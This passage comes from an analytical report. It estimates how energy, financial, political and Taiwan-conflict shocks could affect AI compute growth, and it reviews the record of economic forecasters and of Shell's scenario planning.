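TSMC's results fit that forecast. Its third-quarter profit was a record. Its gross margin fell, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the drop to larger shipments of chips made with TSMC's newest process. Any effect of energy costs was too small to stand out.

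Higher electricity prices also add little to AI developers' compute costs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025 and cites press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts and ran continuously, and electricity cost an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the power would have cost about $660 million, or 4% of the $16 billion. Doubling the electricity price would then have raised the cost of compute by about 4%. American data centers have not faced an increase that large because US gas prices stayed stable, as the previous section noted.

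Getting connected to the grid is a bigger problem than the price of power. CNAS names power for data centers as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. Developers may wait years for a grid connection, and those that install their own gas turbines have to wait for the turbines. A war could lengthen these waits if countries that lost Gulf fuel ordered new power equipment. No one appears to have measured whether the war in Iran has done so. If it has, the delays would almost entirely affect data centers due in 2028 or later and would hardly affect current models.

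### Finance

Large technology companies have paid for most of their AI data centers with cash from their other businesses. A financial shock reaches them slowly, because managers don't cut their plans until it has reduced that cash or raised the cost of borrowing. Companies that build data centers with borrowed money have less protection. If the interest rate on new loans rises by two percentage points, a developer borrowing $10 billion pays $200 million more a year, and the project may no longer be worth building.

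The big technology companies are losing some of their protection against outside shocks. 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动* (2026) summarizes a research note from the Chinese broker China Securities on four large American technology companies. In the third quarter of 2026, their cash spending on equipment and buildings was 108% higher than a year earlier, while the cash from their operations rose only 10.4%. Together they spent $25 billion more than they took in, and only Microsoft's operations still covered its spending. However, *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), from the technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that customers have booked cloud capacity into 2028.

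No measured fall in total capital spending followed the outside shocks of 2025 or 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the figures for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta:

| Date | The four companies' planned spending for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January, before the war on Iran | Over $640 billion |
| July, after five months of war | $720–745 billion |
| October | $720–740 billion |

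The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, so their October plans imply roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. Only Microsoft cut its plan in October, by $5 billion, or about 3%, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald does not say what delayed the suppliers. We can't tell from the totals what the companies would have spent without a war, and AI's rapid growth could hide a substantial effect of the war.

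The fall in AI shares came mostly too late to affect those plans. It was already under way on October 15, when TSMC reported its record profit and its shares fell anyway (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). The Next Web reported in November that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Nobody can measure the sell-off's effect on data centers until the next full set of company plans, due early in 2027.

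It's also hard to say how far the sell-off was an outside shock. A Korean report on the October sell-off, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), cites calls to slow AI development, doubts about whether AI investments would pay, and fears of higher interest rates after a rise in US inflation. The first two come from AI itself and the third is largely external. Reuters, covering the November drop, also cited worries that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

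TSMC disagreed with the market. It told investors that it had checked its customers' finances and the power available to them and saw no sign of weaker demand, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but it also kept its investment plan for the year at $60–64 billion. It had reason to be careful about that plan, as its chief executive has said that expanding for demand that turned out not to be real would be a disaster for the company.

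No one appears to have published an estimate of how much an outside shock has delayed an AI model's release. Developers rarely explain their release dates in enough detail to make one possible. The evidence on rationing suggests that companies short of compute first restrict the use of current models, which would hide the shortage's effect on later ones.

### Politics

Political decisions can affect AI development within days, as tariffs do, or over years, as local construction bans do. Tariffs are the main example from 2025. In *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects US data centers to install more than $1.4 trillion worth of chips by 2030, most of them imported. An illustrative 25% tariff would therefore cost up to $350 billion.

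The US government avoided most of this cost by exempting chips. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on every country, including 32% on Taiwan, but left semiconductors for a separate decision (Mickle, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, New York Times). Epoch AI estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025 and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Tariffs that exempted chips therefore did not stop the buildout, but these figures are weak evidence of what a tariff on AI chips would do.

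Mickle reports that the US commerce secretary told chip companies to buy half of their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. TSMC later agreed to buy land for at least five more plants in Arizona. Its second Arizona factory will begin production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, though TSMC attributes its faster expansion to customer demand. American chips cost over 25% more to make, so the policy makes compute more expensive in years without a crisis but gives some protection against losing Taiwan's supply.

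Local opposition works more slowly. On November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count as reported by Political Wire, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The news organization Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. The measures would restrict construction but not affect existing models. Developers can also move to other towns, although each move may put them at the back of a new queue for power. One month after the votes, there is no measured effect on construction. The first effects would probably appear in data centers due in 2028 or 2029.

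In a war, governments may also reserve scarce supplies for their armed forces or their own industries. So far the examples from the war on Iran concern materials and fuel: China held back its helium, and the United States considered limiting exports of diesel, which many data centers keep for backup generators. A larger war could lead governments to claim chips and data centers too, for uses including military AI.

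### What a conflict over Taiwan would do to compute

A war over Taiwan would probably involve all four routes. Bloomberg Economics (2026) has published some of the most detailed estimates of what such a war would cost. It considers an all-out war or a full blockade unlikely for now, and a gradual worsening of tensions most likely. For simplicity, it assumes a war or blockade would last a year, though it thinks either would probably end sooner.

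| Scenario | World GDP after one year | US GDP | China's GDP | Output of advanced electronics, such as phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% | −75% outside China |
| Blockade of Taiwan | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% | −60% |
| Worse tensions without a crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% | No cut-off of chips assumed |

The electronics figures are based on the assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply. In the extreme case where every industry that uses chips stopped production, a war would reduce world GDP by more than 15%. An earlier McKinsey study, written for the US chip industry in 2022 and obtained by Mickle, estimated that US output would fall by 11% if the supply of chips from Taiwan stopped.

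The effect on AI depends mainly on how many advanced chips would be lost. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips, which do the calculating, by 62%. CNAS's figure of 90% for TSMC is higher, probably because it covers a narrower class of chips. The 90% figure is the better guide for AI because Nvidia, AMD and other designers rely on TSMC's most advanced processes. Factories in Arizona would not yet make up for much of the loss. Nvidia's first US-made AI chip, produced there in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins it to other chips.

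A simple calculation converts these figures into a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so the industry added two units for every unit in use at the start of the year. Suppose compute would otherwise triple again, but a conflict reduces new deliveries for one year. The calculation ignores chips that wear out and chips waiting to be installed.

| Fall in deliveries for one year | Growth of the stock of AI compute | Delay compared with the earlier trend |
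|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | None |
| 62% | 1.76 times | About 6 months |
| 90% | 1.2 times | About 10 months |
| 100% | No growth | 12 months |

A one-year interruption delays compute by at most a year, and compute never falls below its starting level. The danger is a long interruption. If the fabs (chip factories) survived a blockade, exports might take months to restart. If a war destroyed them, companies would need at least the usual two to four years to build replacements, without many of TSMC's engineers and suppliers. Compute would then be delayed for about as long as the interruption lasted. AI's abilities would probably be delayed less, because researchers could keep improving software with the chips they had.

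Chip inventories would keep production going only briefly. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, while the McKinsey study estimated that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips for several months. AI developers would be better protected than phone makers, because they can keep using the chips they have, while phone makers need new chips for every phone they sell. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that without earlier investment in other factories, the United States would have no good options for responding.

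Analysts disagree about which country would gain from an invasion of Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would hurt the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and might give China a decisive lead. The West depends on new chips from Taiwan, while US export controls have already pushed China to rely more on its own. But China also uses chips made in Taiwan, and the United States would stop whatever chip sales to China it still allowed. American companies would also start with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

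Both arguments can be right at different times. In the first year or two, the balance would depend on the American stock. After that, it would depend more on new production, and so on whether Chinese factories or those in Arizona and elsewhere expanded faster. A forecaster who expects the most important AI advances in 2027 should therefore give more weight to the existing stock than one who expects them in the 2030s.

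### Where shocks offset each other and where they compound

Chips are now the scarcest input for many AI developers, which limits the harm from other shocks because, as in the earlier example, the smallest input sets capacity. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced chips was about three times what it could make. If that were real demand, a financial crisis could halve orders and the factories making these chips would still be full. But customers order more than they need when they fear a shortage, as they did after the pandemic, so real demand is probably lower, and nobody knows by how much. If the sell-off reduces orders only a little, it may mainly shorten the queue.

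A forecaster can make the same allowance within a single crisis. For each industry, Bloomberg Economics compares the loss from the chip shortage with the loss from disrupted trade and counts only the larger. A car factory that has no chips loses nothing more when its export route closes.

One shock can also make a vulnerability to another matter less. Taiwan's new dependence on American helium would matter a great deal if something interrupted American supplies while trade with Taiwan was otherwise normal, but it would hardly matter in a full blockade, because finished chips could not leave the island anyway.

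Shocks compound when one weakens the response to another. CNAS describes a case involving power and chips. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, so the chipmaker builds less capacity. When the power becomes available, the company has to wait again, this time for chips. TSMC tries to avoid this by studying power supplies itself, and has sent a team to the United States to check on data center construction.

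A fuel shock may also tighten finance, because expensive oil raises inflation, central banks respond with higher interest rates, and data center developers then pay more to borrow. Some of this may have happened in the autumn of 2026, when oil was near $100 a barrel and investors feared higher rates, but no one has measured how much of that fear the war caused. Financial effects would also add to the damage from a Taiwan conflict. Bloomberg Economics says its estimates of that damage may be too low because US share prices and investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI, which the loss of Taiwan's factories could end.

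Finally, a buffer that absorbs one shock may not be available for the next. The United States sold its federal helium reserve in 2024, two years before the war made it valuable. In 2026, governments released a record 400 million barrels of oil from their emergency stocks, and Taiwan restarted idle coal plants. Qatar's damaged gas plants will take years to recover. AI companies came through the first shock with no measured loss of chips, but if a second came in 2027, some of the same protections would already be in use.

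## How did forecasters do when oil, trade and financial shocks came together?

AI forecasters have almost no record of forecasting during several large shocks at once, but economic forecasters have a long one. Since about 1970 they have published regular predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment, and three times a cluster of shocks has made those predictions badly wrong. A fourth cluster, the 2025 tariffs followed by the 2026 war on Iran, is not over.

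The forecasters made three kinds of error. A forecaster who did not expect an event missed a shock. One who saw the risk of two events but treated them as separate missed a link. One who knew the shocks had arrived together but wrongly estimated the harm misjudged the effect. These errors have different remedies. More accurate probabilities for combined events would correct a missed link, but they would not help a forecaster who had both shocks in the model and got their effect on jobs wrong.

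*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) suggests a way to tell some of these errors apart. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, led this independent review of the Bank's forecasts after the inflation of 2021 to 2023. It recommends rebuilding an old forecast with the true values of its outside assumptions, such as the price of oil. Any error that remains must come from the model or the forecaster's judgment rather than from a missed shock. The test can't detect a missed link, which depends on what the forecaster believed at the time, so the forecaster's own notes are the best evidence of one.

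| Episode | Forecast made about a year ahead | What happened | Miss | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | US real growth in the year to early 1975 | Deep recession | 7.0 points too high | Missed shock, then misjudged effect |
| 2007–09 | US growth of 2.6% in 2008 | −3.3% | 5.9 points too high | Missed link |
| 2020–23 | UK inflation, mid-2021 to 2023 | Peak of 11.1% | Typically 4.6 points, mostly too low | Missed shock, then misjudged effect |
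| 2025–26 | Over $640 billion of spending by four US technology companies in 2026 | $720–740 billion on October's plans | About 12–15% too low | Missed shock, with little visible effect |

### Oil and food, 1973 to 1975

In 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates between major currencies broke down, food prices jumped, and Arab oil producers began an embargo in October. Few forecasters had allowed for a steep rise in the oil price, though planners at Shell had considered one.

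The median of five leading US forecasts understated inflation over the year to the third quarter of 1974 by 5.4 percentage points. Forecasters made those predictions around the time the embargo began, so the error came mostly from not anticipating the shock. Their worst error on growth was for the year to the first quarter of 1975, when the median forecast of real growth was 7.0 points too high. They made that forecast in early 1974, when the embargo was several months old and oil was already expensive, so they knew about the shock but misjudged its effects.

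Forecasts of total spending, meaning output valued at current prices, looked much better. For the four one-year periods ending in each quarter of 1974, the median forecast of growth in total spending was off by at most 1.1 points. Over the same periods, forecasts of real growth were 3.3 to 4.1 points too high and forecasts of inflation were 4.0 to 5.4 points too low. An oil shock raises prices and lowers output, so the two errors nearly canceled, and checking only total spending would have missed them.

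Most of the decade's errors on growth fell in the nine quarters from early 1974 to early 1976, when the average error was 3.6 points. In the other 25 quarters between 1971 and mid-1979, it was 0.6 points. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found in 1992 that the underestimates of inflation in 1973–75 and 1978–80 were still by far the largest in a record going back to 1971. Forecasters gained a reputation for always underestimating inflation, then overestimated it heavily in 1983.

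Economists still disagree about why the shocks of the 1970s came together. Blinder and Rudd (2013), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, defend the traditional account, which attributes the inflation of 1973–74 to food and energy prices and the removal of US price controls. Barsky and Kilian (2000), in *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s*, blame monetary policy instead. As evidence, they point out that the prices of other industrial commodities surged before the oil price did.

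The explanation for the oil shock affects what kind of error forecasters made. If loose money was driving up commodity prices in general, the shocks shared a cause, and forecasters who treated oil as an unrelated surprise had missed a link. If the traditional account is right, the oil shock was mainly a political event that happened to follow a bad year for food. Blinder and Rudd say they can rebut several versions of the monetary argument. The embargo can't easily explain the rise in other commodity prices that came before it, but a strong world economy could have caused that rise without any mistake by central banks.

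### Oil and banks, 2007 to 2009

In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, Potter (2011) reviewed the forecasts of the research staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from inside the institution. In October 2007 the staff predicted that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008, but it shrank by 3.3%. The forecast was off by 5.9 points, although based on the previous two decades, a forecast like this should have been within 1.3 points of the outcome 70% of the time.

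Part of that figure comes from later revisions to the data. The first official estimates showed only a mild fall in output in 2008, so the forecast looked less bad at the time. But the unemployment rate is hardly ever revised, and the staff's April 2008 forecast underestimated the rate at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people.

Potter lists three main failures. The first was a missed shock: the staff played down the risk of a large fall in house prices because they did not find convincing evidence that houses were overvalued. They also paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance. The third failure was a missed link, because the staff had a good understanding of the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007 but could not connect it to output and jobs until 2008.

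Even after the staff had made the connection, they underestimated its effect. They did not put the chance of a recession as deep as the real one above 15% until the fall of 2008. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the New York Fed, pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. Adding the relationship between such falls and depressions to the calculation raised the chance to about 50%. Barro's correction was a conditional forecast. The staff already knew how far shares had fallen, but they had not used what followed similar falls elsewhere to estimate the risk.

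The 2008 downturn involved an oil shock as well as a banking crisis. The price of oil doubled between June 2007 and June 2008, a larger rise than in any of the four earlier oil shocks that Hamilton (2009) compares it with in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08*. He attributes the rise to strong demand and stagnant world production, whereas most earlier shocks came from physical disruptions of supply. Consumers responded much as they had in earlier shocks, by spending less, particularly on American cars. Hamilton argues that without this response, economists would probably not have called the first year of the downturn a recession.

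In one of the models in Hamilton's survey, oil accounts for almost all of the downturn of 2008. In a post quoted by Crossing Wall Street's *Is Oil to Blame?*, Hamilton doubts that result, since housing was clearly important too. But housing had taken 0.94 percentage points off US growth in the year to the third quarter of 2007 without causing a recession. This suggests that the economy could withstand the housing slump while oil was cheap, but not the slump and expensive oil together. The evidence falls short of proof, because the models estimate the effect of oil from earlier episodes with no comparable housing slump.

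Forecasters were also drawing on a misleading record. From the mid-1980s to 2007 the US economy was unusually stable, a period economists call the Great Moderation. Like the forecaster described earlier, those who relied on this period had records covering only calm years. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, the New York Fed economists Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure how far that calm had made the coming recession look nearly impossible. Potter calls complacency after the Great Moderation the biggest failure, and adds that analysts who had distrusted the calm, such as Nouriel Roubini, were better at judging how bad things could get.

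### Pandemic and war, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2022, a pandemic closed businesses, supply chains broke down, and Russia invaded Ukraine. Bernanke reports that from the start of 2021, the world oil price rose by about 150% by June 2022 and the British gas price rose by 520% by August 2022. The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts made a year ahead. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses.

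| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Average of outside forecasters, UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Bernanke concludes that very large errors were probably inevitable, because forecasters all over the world made them at the same time. These shared errors are good evidence that the Bank of England was no worse than its peers, but weaker evidence that the shocks were to blame. Central banks use similar models and read each other's work, so a shared flaw would produce the same pattern. Bernanke allows for this, saying that any deficiencies in method were common to central banks in general.

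Later work suggests that the Bank of England first missed the shock and then misjudged its effects. According to Central Banking's *BoE's new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors*, the Bank's review of its own forecasts found that energy prices and world export prices explain why it underestimated the surge in inflation. After inflation peaked, the errors came from not fully modeling how workers would win higher wages to make up for higher prices. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) argue in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* that the Bank could also have reacted faster, because its forecasts for the next period kept missing in the same direction, which should have signaled that something had changed. They find that a method that extended the new trend would have been accurate. However, they chose the method after the outcome was known, and a method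 that follows every new trend will do badly when a surge is brief.

Growth forecasts were off by even more. Those made a year before the first lockdowns were too high by nearly 25 percentage points at worst, clearly because they missed the pandemic. A year later everyone knew about the pandemic, but the Bank of England's growth forecast for one quarter of 2021 was still about 10 points too high, and the average outside forecast was about 10 points too low. The Bank and the outside forecasters disagreed about how quickly the economy would reopen and what support the government would withdraw.

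The pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine had largely separate causes, so there was little link between them for forecasters to miss. But both raised prices, which made them hard to handle together. The second wave of inflation arrived while central banks were trying to decide whether the first would fade. Goodhart and Pradhan compared the forecasts of several central banks and judged that any policy mistakes those banks made in 2021 and 2022 were due largely to forecasting errors.

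### Tariffs and Iran, 2025 to 2026

It's too early to judge forecasts of growth and inflation for the latest episode, since full figures for 2026 won't be available until next year. For AI, the closest thing to a forecast is the spending plans of the largest American technology companies. In Fitzgerald's totals, the four companies' plans for 2026 rose between January and October, despite the war on Iran. A forecaster who relied on the January total would not have foreseen the war, but would still have guessed about 12–15% too low.

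The analysts who feared in March that the war would cut Taiwan's chip production identified the shocks correctly but expected too much harm, whereas the forecasters of 1974 and 2008 had expected too little. Blinder and Rudd discuss several changes in the economy that may explain why oil shocks now do much less damage than in the 1970s, which is one reason the analysts' error is not surprising.

The comparison with spending also has a weakness that recalls 1974. Spending depends on prices as well as on how many chips and buildings companies buy, and the price of memory has soared. Some of the extra $80–100 billion must reflect higher prices for the same equipment. Companies may therefore have spent more than they planned but installed less computing power than they expected, and it is impossible to tell from the totals whether they did.

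### How often forecasters see a recession coming

Forecasters almost always miss a recession a year ahead, and the evidence goes beyond three famous failures that could have been bad luck. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period with 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. It compares the average private forecast with the International Monetary Fund's.

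| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions predicted by private forecasters, of 153 | Recessions predicted by the IMF, of 153 | Private forecasters' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 27 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 33 |

All five of the private forecasters' successful early predictions came in the later part of the period. Before the Great Recession, they had missed 70 out of 70 recessions. The IMF has the same weakness. Brigden, an economist quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found that since 1988 the IMF had never predicted a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

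Loungani had reached similar results with older data. In a summary published by the San Francisco Fed (2002), the average growth forecast for a recession year was a little above 3% in April of the year before, fell to 2% by October, and reached about zero only in the recession year itself. Recoveries were much easier to forecast. At the start of a recovery year, the average error in industrialized countries was about 0.3 percentage points, compared with almost 2 points at the start of a recession year. US forecasters also had trouble predicting recessions before 1992. *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* examined ten forecasts for the downturn years 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, and eight of them predicted that output would keep rising.

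The count of 5 in 153 makes forecasters look worse than they are. A forecaster who reports the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes will rarely predict negative growth a year ahead, even when worried about a recession. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% in a normal year and −3% in a recession, and puts the chance of recession at 30%, well above the usual 12%. The average forecast is 1.2%, which counts as a miss if a recession follows. The forecast would fall below zero only if the forecaster thought a recession more likely than not.

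A fairer test compares forecasts for recession years with forecasts for other years. In April of the year before, the two hardly differed. An and colleagues find that they begin to diverge only around the middle of that year, and that forecasters then revise in the right direction but far too slowly. The early forecasts therefore contained little warning of any sort, and that criticism holds even after allowing for the arithmetic.

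An and colleagues also checked whether financial crises explain the forecasting failure. They left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and the results barely changed. Forecasters miss ordinary recessions about as reliably as dramatic ones like those of 1974 and 2008. Simultaneous shocks seem to make the errors larger, but there is little evidence that they make a downturn harder to predict.

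Forecasters also miss booms. Their growth forecasts for unusually strong years were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the same year. An and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasters lack information or use models that cannot produce large swings, rather than simply being afraid to announce bad news.

### The defense of the baseline

Forecasters can reply that much of this record is an unfair test, because a baseline forecast leaves out major shocks by design and a year with one can't prove it wrong. Bernanke calls such a forecast conditional, and the forecaster need not believe the assumptions behind it. The Bank of England's main forecast, for example, assumes that interest rates will follow the path that markets expect and that the government will do only what it has announced. Such a forecast can be useful without being right. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo,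 2025) summarises the review's position, which is that central banks use forecasts to help them make decisions and to manage market expectations.

The defense works well for the pandemic. Nobody should have expected a growth forecast made in early 2019 to include the lockdowns of 2020, and a central bank that assumed a pandemic in its main forecast each year would nearly always be wrong.

Some forecasts were badly wrong even though they were made after the shock had begun, when the baseline should have included it. The largest error on growth in the 1970s came from forecasts made during the embargo, and the New York Fed made its April 2008 unemployment forecast well into the financial crisis. In 35 of the 153 cases, private forecasters were still predicting growth by October of the recession year.

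A baseline can also leave out events that the forecasters themselves expect, as two Bank of England forecasts show. In February 2021 the Bank predicted high unemployment because it assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to renew it, and the government soon did. In August 2022 the Bank predicted high inflation and a long recession because it assumed that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, which hardly anyone believed. Both forecasts were consistent with their assumptions, but they misled people who thought they showed what the Bank expected to happen.

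Most people who use a forecast do take it that way. Alford (2014), a former New York Fed economist, points out that policy takes a long time to work, so a government that acts on an inaccurate forecast will be following the wrong policy by the time it takes effect. The error from leaving out recessions can be roughly estimated. In An and colleagues' data, 12% of years were recession years, and forecasts for those years made the previous April were too high by 5.85 points on average. If the forecasts for all other years had been right on average, ignoring recessions would have made forecasts too high by about 0.7 points a year.

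A baseline is therefore defensible if the forecaster also says how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did. Bernanke recommends that the Bank publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast, and mentions that these could cover combinations of risks. But in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank, one contributor warns that scenario-based guidance on interest rates may make investors demand a higher return for holding British assets.

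### What carries over to AI

Agreement among forecasters of inflation or AI is poor evidence that they have allowed for shocks. The Bank of England's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of outside forecasters, so a reader who consulted both learned almost nothing extra. The AI Futures Project's forecasters agree on 2027 partly because they rely on the same estimate of Anthropic's progress. Their agreement may be well founded as a judgment about AI, but it is not evidence about the risk of a war.

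Slow revision also appears in AI forecasting. An and colleagues find that forecasters notice a change but adjust only part of the way, in recessions and booms alike. Todd's halfway forecasts of AI in early 2025 fit this pattern. Castle and colleagues' advice to watch for repeated misses in one direction would have caught the problem, since nearly every AI capability forecast that Todd scored was too low. The advice would be more useful for AI than for inflation, because developers release new models every few months and each release is a chance to check the forecasts.

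Forecasters of AI could also adopt Bernanke's method of rebuilding old forecasts. They could record the AI Futures Model's present forecast, wait two years, and rerun the model with the compute that developers actually had. If the new run were accurate, the original error would have come from missing a shock to compute or misjudging its growth. If it were still wrong, the model of AI progress itself would be at fault. Without such a test, a forecaster whose predicted date slips after a war in Taiwan could attribute the whole error to the war.

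Other lessons depend on how whole economies behave. The Bank of England's later errors came from wages rising to catch up with prices, and from its guesses about how people and the government would respond. Wage bargaining has no obvious counterpart in a forecast of when AI will be able to write software, though it matters a good deal in a forecast of AI's effect on jobs. Recoveries are easy to forecast because economies usually return to something near their normal growth. AI compute has no comparable normal rate, and a recovery in demand does not bring back a destroyed chip factory.

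In 2008, forecasters missed that losses on houses would force banks, which had borrowed heavily, to cut lending to everyone else. AI companies could spread losses in the same way if they build data centers with borrowed money, but not if they use their own cash. The lesson from 2008 will therefore apply more closely to AI the more the industry borrows.

The results of the recession studies can't be applied to AI at all. An and colleagues could count how often forecasters predicted a recession because they had 153 recessions in 63 countries to examine. Advanced AI chips come from essentially one supply chain, which has never had a long interruption, so nobody can work out from past cases how often AI forecasters would predict one.

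## What does scenario planning add?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for events that have few or no precedents, such as a long interruption in the supply of AI chips. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of how events might unfold. AI 2027 is a single scenario, but planners write several and work out how a decision would turn out in each. They hope to find a plan that does reasonably well in all of them, or at least to learn which events would make it fail.

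### From nuclear war to oil

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces scenario planning from American work on thermonuclear defense after the Second World War to company planning in the late 1960s. The physicist Herman Kahn developed nuclear strategy at RAND, then left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations. According to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), Kahn offered clients "metaphors and historical analogues" in place of statistics. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client.

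In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise in which Kahn's institute imagined the world up to 2000. Shell took two futures from it, which Andersson (2021) describes in *Ghost in a Shell*. The "Belle Epoque" had free trade and steady growth, while the "world of internal contradictions" had rising tension, protectionism and heavy government control of industry.

Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his first scenarios, for Shell's French company, combined uncertainty about whether natural gas would be plentiful with uncertainty about whether France would open up its oil market. That gave four scenarios, but the strategies they suggested were obvious, simplistic and in conflict with each other. Still, the planners learned which outcomes were already more or less inevitable by studying the uncertainties closely.

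### Did Shell foresee the 1973 oil shock?

Wack's account of Shell's scenarios is more modest than the usual claim that they predicted the 1973 oil shock. The company's anniversary book, Shell (2013), lists a case study on its "1973 oil shock scenario success".

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. In the other, supplies kept up with demand. The planners included the second family mainly to show managers how much would have to go right for this to happen. Its "three miracles" scenario required huge oil discoveries, producers willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

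The discoveries alone were very unlikely. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding enough, but only a very small chance that all of them would. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the joint probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Wack used a joint probability to show that the future most managers expected was close to impossible.

Even so, Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers prepared for a disruption in the months that followed. The planners made the disruption their central case in 1973, and the embargo that October convinced the remaining doubters.

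The historian Madureira (2014) examined what Western experts expected before the shock and found that Shell's planners were among the few who were nearly right. The table compares their expectations with events.

| | What Shell's planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sharp rise in the oil price | Sharp rise |
| Timing | From about 1975 | October 1973 |
| Size | Price doubles to $5 a barrel by 1975 | Sudden fourfold rise |
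| Cause | Tight market and producers' own interests, with or without a war | The same pressures, set off by an Arab-Israeli war |

The planners therefore understood the pressure on the market but not the event that would release it. It is also unclear how much credit the scenario method deserves, because James Akins, an official at the US State Department, reached much the same conclusion by studying recent history and drawing on his close knowledge of Middle Eastern governments. Other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. All of these people understood the oil market well.

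Historians disagree about whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Fosbrook doubts that they affected its operations much and attributes the method's fame partly to business schools. Turnbull partly agrees but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Nobody seems to have shown how much money the scenarios saved.

Wack says Shell's planners did not know when the oil shock would come, so they simulated it before, during and after an ordinary business downturn. He says this led Shell to prepare for a much worse economic decline than it would otherwise have expected. But Madureira says Shell's scenarios missed the recession and inflation that followed the shock. Wack was writing 12 years later, as a consultant on scenarios, which is a reason for caution. Both accounts could be partly right if Shell expected a slowdown but based its size on a doubling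 of the oil price rather than a quadrupling. Either way, the simulations were sensible, since the leading US forecasters badly misjudged the embargo's effect on growth.

Shell's later record is mixed. In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) studies the company's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and finds that its scenarios missed some major changes there. A critic quoted in E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* argued that Shell had concentrated on climate change and overlooked the threat of a pandemic. Defenders reply that these misses are irrelevant because Shell's method, as Harvard Business Review (2013) put it, "has never really been about predicting the future". That is fair, but it also means Shell's supporters cannot use 1973 as proof that the method works.

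### How planners build a set of scenarios

Suppose a government is deciding in early 2027 whether to build a national data center that would open in 2029. A planner would begin with that decision, because it determines which events matter, and then list the forces that could change the outcome, such as progress in AI, the supply of chips, the price of power, interest rates, trade rules and public opinion.

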